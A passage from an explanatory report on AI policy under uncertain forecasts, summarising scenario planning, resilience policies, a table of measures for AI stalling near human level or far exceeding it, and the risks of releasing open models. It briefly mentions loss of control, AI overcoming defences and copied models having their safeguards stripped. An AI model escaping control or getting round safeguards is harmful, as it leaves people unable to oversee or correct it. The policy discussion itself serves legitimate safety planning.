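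Mengesha and colleagues prefer to ask what a government must be able to do in many scenarios. In a small pilot, they found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful under nearly every way of setting priorities. Being able to stop a model from operating was useful less often, but sometimes decisive. They rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, mostly by their own judgement, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The approach is still promising because a government can use it without first agreeing on a probability.

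Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in April 2026, similarly want governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack they think unlikely. They think a good strategy is flexible enough to change objectives, adapts to surprises and withstands shocks. They also recommend that governments name in advance the observations that would force them to reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. METR's November results put the best models at tasks of about a working week, so the first of these could be only one or two doublings in task length away, and a government that reviews its plans once a year might miss it.

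### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that don't depend on a forecast. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend four kinds of *resilience policies*, which limit damage whatever its source. The first kind protects society in general, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the knowledge that good policy requires, through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third is direct protection, such as early warning systems, better defences, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. The fourth spreads AI widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

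They oppose restrictions on who may build or hold powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open models. They think such rules are hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. But they accept that their fourth category of resilience policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

The table compares these measures under two assumptions about the ceiling of current methods.

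| Measure | If AI stalls at about human level | If AI goes far beyond human level |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | Helps | Helps, but does little against loss of control |
| Research, transparency and government expertise | Helps | Helps |
| Early warning, defences, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps, though AI may overcome some defences |
| Competition, open models and several regulators | Helps defenders, but also some attackers | May make AI harder to control |
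| Safeguards on a company's own models | Help against misuse | Help only while they hold |
| Legal power to stop a dangerous model | Seldom needed | Could be decisive |
| Restricting who may build or hold powerful AI | Reduces some misuse, but concentrates power | Could help a lot if countries enforce it together |

Research and early warning are worth funding however capable AI becomes, so a government can start on them without knowing. The hardest choice is about open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. Hong and colleagues tested models without classifiers, so their participants had roughly the help a novice would get from an open model of the same quality. Their results make it more reasonable to release an open model as capable as the best models of mid-2025, but they can't be used to judge whether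 releasing one like Astra would be safe.
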